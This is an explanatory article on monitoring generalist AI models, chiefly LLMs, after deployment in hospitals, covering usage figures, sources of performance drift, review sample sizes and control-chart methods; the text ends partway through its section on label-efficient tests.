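# Monitoring generalist AI models in healthcare after deployment as they grow more capable

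## What are generalist medical models, and what does monitoring them involve?

A generalist medical model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model, usually a large language model (LLM), that developers train on broad data and people can use for many medical tasks without retraining it. Hospitals use such models to draft notes and search patient records, doctors ask them clinical questions, and patients ask them about symptoms. Post-deployment monitoring means checking how a system performs and how people use it once it is in service. The related term in medical device law is postmarket surveillance, and in the European Union's AI Act, post-market monitoring. Much of the writing on monitoring consists of recommendations. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 25 earlier reviews and found little mature evidence from systems in routine care.

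### Two models in one hospital

A hospital may run a generalist model alongside a task-specific one, which does a single medical job. A typical task-specific model predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its developers trained it on labelled records from a defined group of patients. It uses measurements such as heart rate and laboratory results to calculate a risk score, and staff get an alert when the score passes a chosen threshold. The chart later shows which patients developed sepsis, so the hospital can count the cases the model caught, the cases it missed and the false alarms. Independent researchers did this with the Epic Sepsis Model, which many hospitals had adopted. El Arab and colleagues report that its scores distinguished poorly between patients with and without sepsis, its sensitivity was low and it risked overwhelming staff with alerts. The check was straightforward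 because the model has one output and the record eventually contains the right answer.

The generalist model in the same hospital has no single type of output to check. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that one LLM can turn the transcript of a clinic visit into a draft note, answer a clinical question and translate a patient's instructions without being trained specifically for any of these tasks. Each task has a different standard for a correct output. A note can be accurate line by line but leave out an allergy, an answer can rest on a guideline that has since changed, and a translation can read fluently but give the wrong dose. What later happens to the patient can't show whether the draft note was good.

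A task is a particular job in a particular workflow, such as drafting discharge instructions, while a capability is a general function that many tasks use, such as summarization. Kellogg and colleagues find that writing discharge summaries, preparing for outpatient visits and drafting visit notes all use summarization.

### How widely clinicians and patients use them

Some of the best usage counts come from hospitals that built their own products and kept the logs. In September 2025, Stanford Medicine opened ChatEHR, a chat window inside the electronic health record, to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers (such as nurse practitioners). *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,075 trained users and 23,000 sessions in roughly the first three months. By July 2026, ChatEHR had passed 3,400 active users and 150,000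 sessions, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page.

Duke University's health system has a similar tool, Scout, which answers questions about one patient's record and attaches a citation to each claim. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,635 users, 80,465 tasks and 46,485 distinct prompts over 11 months. Direct patient care was the purpose of 92.5% of the tasks. Two thirds of the users arrived in the 29 days after Duke opened the tool to the whole system in July 2026. Vanderbilt's health system went further by launching an ambient scribe, software that listens to a visit and drafts the note, across the whole organisation at once. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2026) describes that launch.

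Doctors also use tools built outside hospitals. In *Use of large language models by academic hospitalists*, Bressman, Auerbach and colleagues (2026) surveyed hospital physicians at eight US institutions and found that 67.1% of respondents had used an LLM in clinical practice. Most of these users named OpenEvidence, a tool for medical questions, and more than half named ChatGPT. They mainly asked these tools about diagnosis and management. Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment, so a hospital that monitored only its own record-search tool could miss the uses closest to a medical decision.

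Patients' use is harder to count because much of it happens in consumer products whose logs belong to the developers. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google employees, describes general-purpose models as an important way for the public to look into symptoms, find care and manage illness. The trade magazine 24x7 reported that ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, ranked AI chatbots as its top hazard for 2026. Patients also encounter these models indirectly, when a hospital uses one to put medical language into plain words or to draft replies to their messages.

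### What a deployed product consists of

A clinician who opens ChatEHR or Scout is using a product with several parts. One part is the foundation model, the underlying general model, which often comes from another company. The vendor is the company that supplies the model or the product built on it, and the deploying institution is the hospital, clinic or health system that puts the product into use. Unusually, Duke and Stanford built their products as well as deploying them.

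A generalist medical system consists of the foundation model, the prompt, retrieved documents, filters, the interface and the user. The prompt is the text given to the model, made up of the builders' standing instructions followed by the user's request. Retrieved documents are passages that a search step finds and adds to the prompt, so that the answer can draw on the patient's chart as well as the model's training. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a system that a university hospital in Brussels set up on its own premises. It connects the model Qwen3-235B to patient data, hospital and regional clinical documents and the medical literature, and is built into the record software. Filters block certain requests or outputs, or check an answer before anyone sees it. The interface determines what the user can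 ask and what appears next to the answer. The user counts as part of the system because a doctor who opens the cited source may catch an error that a hurried colleague would copy into the chart.

Developers can also build a product that uses a generalist model for only one job. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a tool at UC San Diego Health that ran GPT-4 with a single fixed prompt on a few kinds of clinical note and produced only summaries. Stanford runs seven "automations", fixed combinations of prompt and data that do jobs such as screening charts for possible surgical infections, and also offers an open chat window. The automations are almost as easy to define and test as a sepsis model, but the chat window is harder.

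A fault at Duke shows why the parts need separate names. Scout is partly an agentic system, one that plans and carries out several steps, often with software tools, without a person directing each. Its helper programs search the chart, a check confirms that they have returned evidence, and the model then writes the answer. In May 2026 the Duke team found that a helper could fail after it had begun to return evidence, leaving the model with no evidence to rely on when it wrote. The check ran only once, too early to catch this, so the team moved it to just before the final answer. Testing the foundation model alone would have missed the fault, because the fault was not in that model.

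### Testing before deployment and monitoring after it

Testing a product on cases chosen in advance helps people decide whether to release it. After release, monitoring shows how it handles whatever cases arrive, which helps them decide whether to keep it, change it or switch it off. El Arab and colleagues use the term "deployment-proximal evaluation" for evaluation between these two stages, including silent trials, in which a model runs in the live setting but staff do not act on its output.

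A model can do well in tests and still have faults. In a randomized trial at Duke in late 2025, Scout cut the time per task by 37.6%, and reviewers who checked 187 of its claims by hand found none fabricated. A common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible failure rate after zero failures in a sample of *n* at about 3/*n*, or 1.6% here. Users have since run more than 80,000 tasks, many with several claims in the answer, so even a rate well below 1.6% could produce hundreds of fabrications. After the trial, Yeh and colleagues found the evidence-check fault and another in which the model misread doses written out in words and added them up wrongly. They found both through further testing, not by watching live care. This supports thorough testing, but they had no complete series of incidents and so could not say what the testing had missed.

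Testers of a chat interface also don't know which tasks users will bring to it. Shah and colleagues write that no set of benchmarks can anticipate every later use. They sorted clinicians' actual queries into 849 clusters of medical tasks. Of the twenty most common, only ten matched an entry in the task list of MedHELM, a broad collection of medical tests for LLMs. The sorting was rough (two clinicians agreed with the automatic labels about 73.5% of the time), but labelling errors are unlikely to explain a gap that large. Users also change how they ask questions as they gain experience, which Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues cite as a reason for active monitoring. They doubt that relying on complaints and serious incidents is enough. At Stanford, only about 5% of users gave any feedback, which supports that doubt.

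### One monitoring cycle

Monitoring is a loop with five steps: set a baseline, collect signals, compare them with the baseline, investigate, and correct or withdraw the model. Someone has to be responsible for each step. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes how monitoring plans at Stanford specify what to measure, when to review it, who must act and what action to take. The measures fall into three groups: system integrity (whether the system runs), performance (whether its output is right) and impact (whether anyone benefits).

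As a baseline for each automation, Stanford keeps a reference set of patient records, prompts and answers that clinicians have approved. For the chat window, it checked summaries for unsupported claims during the pilot in July 2025, splitting each summary into single facts and looking for each fact in the patient's record. The 447 summaries contained an average of 2.49 unsupported claims each: 0.74 hallucinations, which have no basis in the record, and 1.75 inaccuracies, which contradict it.

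Monitoring draws on logs, which record response times, error codes and the kinds of data people use, and on clinicians' ratings and corrections. Because nobody can read every output, many hospitals and researchers are turning to an automated judge, a language model that grades another system's outputs. At Duke, a person always confirms what the judge flags before anyone reports it as a finding.

**Comparison.** From September to December 2025, Stanford drew a 10% sample of conversations, which contained 719 summaries. These averaged 2.33 unsupported claims each, slightly fewer than in the pilot. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the users had changed and the patients they asked about may have changed too. The average also doesn't measure danger, since it counts a wrong date and a wrong dose equally. Only some mistakes are serious errors, meaning outputs that could plausibly harm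 a patient if someone acted on them. Measures of performance and impact can also differ. Clinicians gave positive feedback on 81% of the output from an automation that looks for patients who may suit hospice care, but they referred only 20% of the patients they had confirmed.

**Investigation.** The next step is to find which part caused a change. Stanford periodically retrieves the same reference patients' data from the record system. If the data now look different, the cause lies in retrieval or in how staff document care, and may not involve the model. To check whether the judge has shifted, *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends re-scoring a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled. It also recommends clinician review of new cases, because the old ones cannot show how well the judge performs on current patients.

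**Correction or withdrawal.** Kellogg and colleagues advise adjusting the prompt, the tools and the retrieval database before changing the model. If the problem is how people use the model, they advise adjusting the interface or staff training. Duke's team dealt with the dose errors by instructing Scout to copy medication details word for word and never to calculate a dose. They added this instruction first to the discharge-summary task, where clinicians had noticed the problem, and later to the standing instructions for every user. If a product counts as a medical device, its manufacturer can agree a change control plan with the regulator, which sets out the changes it may make without a new application. If no repair works, the institution can return to an earlier version or retire the product. Kellogg and colleagues warn that withdrawal gets harder with time, because staff who rely on an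 LLM may lose the skill to do the work without it. After a correction, the monitoring cycle starts again with a new baseline.

### Three questions inside one

The question of whether future models will need continuous, adaptive monitoring combines three questions, and a hospital could reasonably answer each differently.

Whether a hospital should monitor a model depends on what could go wrong that testing did not reveal. Without monitoring, the hospital relies on its tests before launch and on whatever problems staff happen to report.

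Monitoring can also be continuous or periodic, with checks at set intervals. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, combines weekly or monthly reviews with extra ones after an incident, a sudden shift in performance or a system update. Logging every session by computer is cheap, but having clinicians compare summaries with charts is expensive, so Stanford logs all sessions and estimates error rates from a sample.

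Monitoring can also be fixed, with the same targets, intensity and thresholds throughout, or adaptive, with these changing in response to the model, its use and the evidence so far. Duke's rules for saved prompts are adaptive in one respect, because they require more checks as more people use a prompt. A doctor who saves a prompt for private use only has to verify each output. A team must show success above 85% on accuracy, completeness and relevance in at least five patient cases to share a prompt with up to about five people, and must evaluate at least 30 runs to share it with up to about twenty. Prompts approved for everyone undergo ongoing automated fact-checking and audits by an automated judge. Two of the 752 saved prompts in use had reached that level. Nobody has independently validated the thresholds.

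How often monitoring happens and whether it adapts are separate choices. An alarm that checks every output against the same threshold for ten years is continuous but fixed, while a yearly audit that doubles its sample after each change of model is periodic but adaptive. Evidence that models change without warning would favour frequent checks, but justifying new thresholds would require evidence that the old ones had stopped catching the errors that matter. Both choices depend on drift, which is any change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or performance, and on how fast it happens. A vendor can replace a model overnight, while the mix of patients in a clinic may take years to shift.

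## Why does a deployed generalist model's performance change?

Performance depends on the cases a model handles as well as on the model, so it can change even when nobody touches the model. Researchers who work on task-specific models call the usual cause dataset shift: a change in the patients, in the outcomes, or in the relation between them. Let X stand for what the model receives about a patient, such as age and laboratory results, and Y for what it has to predict, such as sepsis. P(X) and P(Y) describe how common each value is, and P(Y|X) is the probability of an outcome given the findings. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, distinguish three kinds of shift:

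- In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. A hospital might use a model on young adults when its developers trained it on elderly patients.
- In label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not. During an outbreak a disease becomes more common, while each sick patient looks much as before.
- In concept shift, P(Y|X) itself changes. A new guideline may attach a different diagnosis to the same findings.

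A shift can worsen one aspect of a model's performance without affecting another. Discrimination is the ability to rank patients by risk. It is usually measured by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Calibration is the match between predicted and actual rates. A model developed at a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis may underestimate the risk at one where 20% do, yet still rank patients well. Guan and colleagues cite research on seven models of acute kidney injury whose discrimination held steady for nine years while their calibration worsened. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* links growing overestimates of risk to falling event rates.

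### Sepsis alerts and hospital deaths

Dataset shift is one possible explanation for the poor results of the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic, a vendor of health record software, built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. University of Michigan researchers checked its scores for 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. They found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, yet raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations. Staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

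The two AUCs differ in definition of sepsis, hospital and period, so the gap between them does not measure decay. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official criteria and removed alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Where the model is used clearly matters, since *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations of the same model with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

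Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems while the old version ran silently. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. Although each site had tuned the new version on its own past patients, the score threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

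Studies that hold location constant isolate the effect of time better. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) trained imitations of commercial sepsis models on a public dataset. The AUC of one imitation, which used Epic's input variables, fell over a decade from 0.729 to 0.525, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

Guan and colleagues also describe a study by Young and Steele, who used 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland hospitals from 2016 to 2018. Four machine-learning models predicted at emergency admission whether a patient would die in hospital, and Young and Steele tracked the models' AUC, accuracy, precision and recall over two and a half years. The models stayed useful for more than a year after training, but their performance gradually declined and they then needed retraining. Tenfold cross-validation, a standard test that repeatedly trains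 a model on nine tenths of the data and checks it on the rest, was a poor predictor of how long the models would stay useful.

The speed of decline varies widely. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), some suicide-risk models trained on eight-year-old data had AUCs more than 17% below those of newly trained models, while a method designed to withstand drift lost 7.65%. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, researchers in Hong Kong found much less change in models that predict death in intensive care. They trained a separate model on each year's admissions from 2008 to 2017 and tested them all on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data had an AUC of 0.852, less than 0.03 below the 0.878 of the model trained on 2017 data. The best model, trained on 2013 data, reached 0.881.

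### Does the same decay affect language models?

Kellogg and colleagues argue that this kind of decay should not be assumed in a language model. They say a sepsis model fits the population that supplied its training data, so it inevitably gets worse as patients come to differ from that population. A language model's developers trained it on a huge and often undisclosed body of text, and most clinical tasks probably lie outside that training distribution from the first day of use. The model was never closely matched to a hospital's patients, so a change in those patients cannot degrade it in the same way. Kellogg and colleagues instead expect performance to vary with context, including medical knowledge, local culture, the deployment environment and the structure of prompts. They still expect a model to behave differently across populations, in ways that are hard to predict.

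A hospital can compare its current patients with those whose data developers used to train a sepsis model. It usually can't do this for a language model, so it has to build a baseline from its own cases. It also can't use the language model's training date to predict when accuracy on local patients will start to slip.

That argument removes one reason to expect decay, but a change in patients can still make performance worse. Suppose a model leaves out something important in 2% of summaries of short charts and 8% of summaries of long ones. If long charts make up a fifth of the work, the overall rate is 3.2%. If the hospital then opens a clinic for patients with many conditions and long charts become half of the work, the rate rises to 5%. The rate can rise like this without any change in the model, and regardless of its training distribution, whenever harder cases become a larger share of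 the work.

The style of clinical notes can also change. If a hospital adopts an ambient scribe, its record-search tool will soon be processing notes drafted by another model, and these may be longer and laid out differently. When guidelines change the recommended treatment, answers that used to be correct become wrong for every kind of model, from sepsis models to chatbots. This is ordinary concept shift, which Kellogg and colleagues allow for when they warn about models tied too tightly to outdated knowledge.

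Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of one job, brings back much of the classical problem. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* (2025) describes Fu-LLM, a version of the general model Qwen2 fine-tuned to judge from interviews whether clinical trial participants had experienced certain outcomes. Such a model has a training population, and later interviews may come to differ from it.

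Kellogg and colleagues base their claim on how developers build language models, and they collected no data to test it. Nobody seems to have run a counterpart to the Maryland study with a language model, keeping the model frozen for years while a hospital's patients change. Until someone does, a hospital has no good basis for assuming that a frozen model's performance will decline or that it will stay stable.

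### What changes in a generalist product

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds to an input. Most causes of change in a generalist product's performance don't alter the weights, and who can notice the change depends on the cause.

| Cause | Do the weights change? | Who can see it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor update | Usually | The vendor; the hospital if the vendor announces it |
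| Edited prompt or retrieval source | No | Whoever made the edit; rarely the clinician |
| Ageing medical knowledge | No | Anyone who compares answers with current guidance |
| Longer inputs | No | Whoever holds logs of input length |
| New uses invented by staff | No | The hospital, if staff use its own tool and it keeps the prompts |
| Users who ask differently | No | Whoever holds the prompts and compares them over time |

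**Vendor updates.** Many products send each request to a model on the vendor's servers. The request names a model, but the name may not identify a fixed set of weights. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, objects that a review of mental health research used "GPT-4" for several snapshots, or dated copies, that behaved differently. Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026), who wrote the review, agree in *Authors' Reply* that one label can cover different versions. Software that requests a dated snapshot should keep the same weights until the vendor retires that snapshot, while software that requests a general name may suddenly get a new model. *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* notes that end users cannot always see such updates, and Kellogg and colleagues make the same point about the institutions that deploy the models.

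An update can make a model better at some things and worse at others. Guan and colleagues give two reasons: developers may tune a model for speed, cost or safety and weaken it elsewhere, and new training can overwrite what the model learned before (catastrophic forgetting). Zhang cites GPT-4, whose accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 snapshots, though this example concerns arithmetic and a model now more than three years old. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model, like the one in Brussels with Qwen3-235B, decides when the weights change.

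**Prompts and retrieval sources.** Rewording the standing instructions can alter every answer a product gives. The Fu-LLM researchers tried three prompts with GPT-4 on their trial-outcome task. Agreement was 87.6% with a plain request, 86.8% with a worked example, and 86.0% with an instruction to reason step by step. Only the difference between the highest and the lowest was statistically significant. Average agreement can hide the effect of an important change, such as the instruction Duke's team added to copy doses word for word. Replacing a document in the retrieval database could likewise change every answer that draws on it. The evidence on retrieval changes in live hospital systems is mainly accounts of individual faults and repairs.

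**Ageing knowledge.** A model with fixed weights keeps the medical knowledge it had when training ended. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that misses a new disease such as COVID-19 or applies old diagnostic criteria. Nothing unusual will appear in the system logs, because the model keeps answering as before. Retrieval can supply newer guidance if someone keeps the documents current. A vendor update may not solve the problem either. In March 2025, researchers gave thyroid cases to three chatbots, and only some of the answers reflected guidelines from 2023 (*Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, 2026).

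A deployed model's performance can change as its inputs get longer. Patients' charts grow with every visit, and a product may start to send the model more of each chart. If the text is longer than the model can take in at once, the software has to cut some of it. Even when the text fits, the model may overlook a fact in a long document. Kellogg and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a hospital's discharge summaries, visit notes and patient instructions each occasionally lack information, and the common cause is inputs above a certain length. Measurements of how performance changes as charts lengthen in a working hospital are hard to find.

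**New uses and new ways of asking.** Kellogg and colleagues warn that staff may develop new uses privately and never report them. The counts of tasks at Stanford and saved prompts at Duke show how varied the work becomes, but not how accuracy changed as uses multiplied.

There is also only anecdotal evidence on whether hospital users get better or worse answers from a model as they gain experience. They may start to write shorter requests, leave out context, copy a colleague's prompt or check the answers less carefully. *A pragmatic workflow* cites research in which models answered differently when someone rephrased a question without changing its meaning, so changes in how users write prompts could plausibly affect the answers.

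### How far answers move between tests

Language models can give different answers to the same question even when nothing in the product has changed. A model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, usually with some randomness, and one different token can change the rest of the answer. This complicates any comparison of a model's answers on two dates. If a model gives its more likely answer to a yes-or-no question with probability *p*, two independent runs will disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.9, they will disagree 18% of the time, even without an update.

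How much this matters depends on the model. *Comparative evaluation of radiological anatomy knowledge and accuracy* (2026) tested three models on anatomy in X-ray images and measured their consistency over time with weighted kappa, a scale on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 scored above 0.94. ChatGPT-5 scored 0.70 in its normal mode and 0.54 in its "thinking" mode, which spends longer on reasoning. Despite its high consistency, Grok 4 was right only 47.4% of the time in normal mode.

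Studies of written answers suggest smaller changes, though they use a less strict measure. *Cloud-Based and Locally Deployed Language Models in Nursing and Health Care* (2026) compared the first answer with answers at five later times, using software to score how similar they were in meaning. Five products built on large models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, scored at least 0.95 out of 1. Grok 2 and a small medical model scored between 0.85 and 0.92. High similarity is only partly reassuring, because such software could give a near-perfect score to two sets of instructions that differ in a single dose.

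Over longer periods, vendors' updates add to this variation. Guan and colleagues describe a study in which researchers gave GPT-4 the same radiology training examination twice, several months apart. It chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of those changes may have been due to chance, and separating chance from the effect of updates would require several runs on each date.

In the thyroid study, researchers gave three chatbots the same 12 scenarios in April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini's answer changed in seven scenarios, Copilot's in five and ChatGPT's in four, a total of 16 out of 36 answers. Some answers moved closer to the guidelines and others moved further away. The Fu-LLM researchers tested GPT-4 on trial outcomes in September 2023, January 2024 and April 2025, and found statistically significant differences in agreement, sensitivity and specificity.

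Other changes were improvements. *Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0* (2025) compared GPT-4o in August 2024 and August 2025 on cases from a molecular tumour board, a group of specialists who use a tumour's genetic profile to choose treatment. The model's mean score rose from 0.5 to 0.88, but on only four cases.

These studies mostly tested small sets of questions on a few dates, outside the products that hospitals connect to their records. They show that answers change over time, but hospitals can't use them to estimate a rate of change for planning. They also provide little evidence that performance steadily improves or declines.

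A model's average performance can improve while some of its answers get worse. *Temporal Reproducibility of Fracture Interpretation in Forensic Radiography* (2026) tested models on the same X-rays twice, a month apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision on about one image in ten. Its accuracy rose, so a hospital tracking only overall accuracy would have recorded an improvement, but its F1 score fell by more than 13 points. The F1 score combines the share of real fractures a model finds with the share of its reported fractures that are real, and it gives no credit for recognising intact bones. Accuracy can rise while F1 falls if a model reports fewer fractures, raising fewer false alarms but missing more broken bones.

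## How can a hospital tell that a model has got worse?

A hospital can't observe a model's error rate directly, so it has to estimate the rate from other signals. Each of these signals can stay steady while the model gets worse, and can also change even if the model's performance hasn't.

| Signal | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' review of a sample | Whether outputs are right, and how serious the mistakes are | Rare errors, unless the sample is very large |
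| Edits and rejections | Which outputs users found unsatisfactory | Errors that a hurried user accepts |
| Complaints and incident reports | Problems obvious enough for someone to report | Errors that nobody noticed or linked to the model |
| Automated grading | Suspect outputs among many thousands | Mistakes that the judge cannot recognise |
| Input statistics | Changes in patients, charts or requests | Whether the answers got worse |
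| Patient outcomes | Whether a prediction came true | Events that treatment prevented, and anything recent |

Software can automatically record how often clinicians edit a model's drafts, but a change in that rate is ambiguous. Suppose clinicians edit 30% of drafts in January and 15% in June. The drafts may have improved, or the clinicians may have stopped reading them closely. To find out, the hospital could ask a second clinician to check a sample of the unedited drafts.

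A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a model is working well. Price argues in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed. If a specific patient suffers an injury with an obvious link to AI, someone might report it to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Worse performance for one group of patients, or a poor fit with a hospital's workflow, falls outside the regular reporting system.

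A hospital can get an early warning by tracking statistics on the model's inputs, such as the average length of charts or the share of requests in Spanish, because nobody has to check the answers first. It can't detect a bad vendor update this way, because the update changes the model's answers but not its inputs.

### Why patient outcomes can mislead

Checking a sepsis model's predictions against patients' outcomes can mislead, because a useful warning leads to treatment that changes the outcome. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 50 of whom would go into septic shock without treatment. Staff treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the cases. The other 20 patients still go into shock, so only 20% of the warnings look correct, although 50% would have come true without treatment. If staff later responded more slowly, more patients would go into shock and the model would appear to improve.

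Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, call this kind of treatment a confounding medical intervention, meaning an action that clinicians take in response to a prediction to prevent the predicted event. They propose using causal inference, a family of statistical methods for estimating what would have happened under a different treatment. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* attributes the same problem to the training data, which was collected when nobody was acting on the model's predictions.

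One remedy is to look only at patients who did not get the extra treatment. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) considers this for patients who might receive antibiotics, since nobody can know what would have happened to a treated patient without them. But clinicians don't treat patients at random. If they treat only the flagged patients who look ill, few untreated patients will have the predicted event, and the model will again seem to raise too many false alarms. To correct for this, statisticians can give more weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. This works only if the record contains the reasons for treatment and some similar patients went untreated.

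A hospital has to decide which question it wants to answer before it chooses its data. For a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days, it might ask how many flagged patients would have been readmitted if nobody had acted on the score. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) calls this a causal monitoring criterion, and explains that the choice of criterion affects whether ordinary records are enough or the hospital needs data from an experiment.

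Outcomes also arrive late. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests using an earlier outcome as a substitute. A hospital with a model that predicts 30-day survival could check how well its scores predict survival at five days, and treat a decline as an early warning.

Outcomes are even harder to use with a generalist model, because many of its tasks involve no prediction to check against them. When a doctor asks it for a diagnosis, the record usually shows the doctor's decision, which may reflect the model's advice, the doctor's own judgement or a test ordered after the model answered.

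### How many outputs clinicians have to review

Reviewing outputs directly avoids the problem with outcomes, but it takes a lot of work to say anything about rare errors. Let *p* be the share of outputs that contain a serious error. If clinicians review *n* outputs drawn at random, the chance that none of them contains one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a clean sample, the highest error rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% level of confidence is the one that would have produced such a sample only 5% of the time:

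(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. With 300 clean reviews, a hospital can say the rate is probably below 1%. To say the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, the hospital needs about 3,000 clean reviews, which would take clinicians 500 hours at ten minutes each.

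A sample of 3,000 reviews is enough only if it contains no serious errors. If it contains one, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the hospital needs about 4,700 reviews to support the same claim. Reviewers must also recognise every serious error. If they catch only 80%, the hospital needs about 3,750 reviews with no serious errors found. The hospital must also select the outputs at random, because charts that reviewers found interesting may not be representative of the rest. Combining several tasks or hospitals would produce 3,000 reviews sooner, but it could hide a problem in one of them.

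Showing that an error rate has changed can take thousands of reviews. If serious errors doubled from 1% to 2% of outputs, a hospital would need about 2,300 reviews from before the change and another 2,300 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. A hospital that reviews 50 outputs a month has almost no chance of noticing.

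### Charts that add up small changes

Waiting for thousands of reviews before comparing two periods could leave patients exposed to a worse model for months. A control chart lets a hospital check results as they come in. The simplest version, the Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when a single value is too far from the normal level, usually more than three standard deviations. It detects a sudden collapse well but can miss a small, lasting change.

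A cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) adds up small excesses over time:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is the number of errors found in week *t*, and *k* is an allowance set a little above the normal weekly number. Each week the hospital adds the new errors to a running total, *S*, and subtracts the allowance. The total can't go below zero, so a long run of good weeks doesn't hide a later decline. When *S* rises above a chosen limit *h*, the chart raises an alarm.

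Suppose clinicians review 100 outputs a week and normally find two errors of any kind. The hospital wants to know if the number doubles to four, so it sets *k* at three, halfway between two and four, and *h* at five.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Running total *S* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The alarm comes in week six. A Shewhart chart with a limit of three standard deviations would not have raised an alarm at all, because no week had the seven errors needed to trigger one.

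A lower limit gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. If errors occur independently, a chart with *h* at five takes about six weeks on average to detect a doubling and raises a false alarm about once every eight years. With *h* at two, it detects the doubling in about three weeks but raises a false alarm roughly every nine months. The better choice depends on how much harm a three-week delay in detection could do and how much an unnecessary investigation costs.

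These figures assume that the hospital knows its normal error rate. In practice it has to estimate that rate from a limited baseline, and *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* raises this problem for many monitoring methods. If the true rate is 2.5 errors a week and the hospital believes it is two, false alarms will be more frequent than planned. Control charts also come from manufacturing, and *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* points out that data there are much more uniform than in hospitals.

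Running more charts makes false alarms more likely. If a hospital runs 20 independent charts and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one is 64%. The hospital can raise the limits, but then each chart takes longer to detect a real decline.

### Tests that need fewer labels

A label is the right answer for a case, such as whether the patient had sepsis. Labels are expensive when a clinician has to supply them, and *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to use fewer. The paper cites a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment, and it describes much current monitoring as manual, sporadic and reactive.

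Their procedure has two stages. The hospital first tests whether its data have changed since before deployment. It can compare inputs without labels, but it needs labels to test for concept shift. If the data have changed, the hospital then tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount, τ. In symbols, it tests whether *M*₀ − *M*₁ > τ, where *M*₀ is performance before deployment and *M*₁ is performance now. Setting τ in advance keeps staff from investigating differences that are statistically detectable but too small to matter to patients.

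Either comparison can use a permutation test. Suppose charts were on average 400 words longer in June than in March. The software pools the charts from both months, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and calculates the difference in average length. It repeats this 1,000 times. If only 12 of the 1,000 splits produce a difference of 400 words or more, *p* = 0.012, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

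The second stage needs labels, and Dolin and colleagues discuss two ways to economise:

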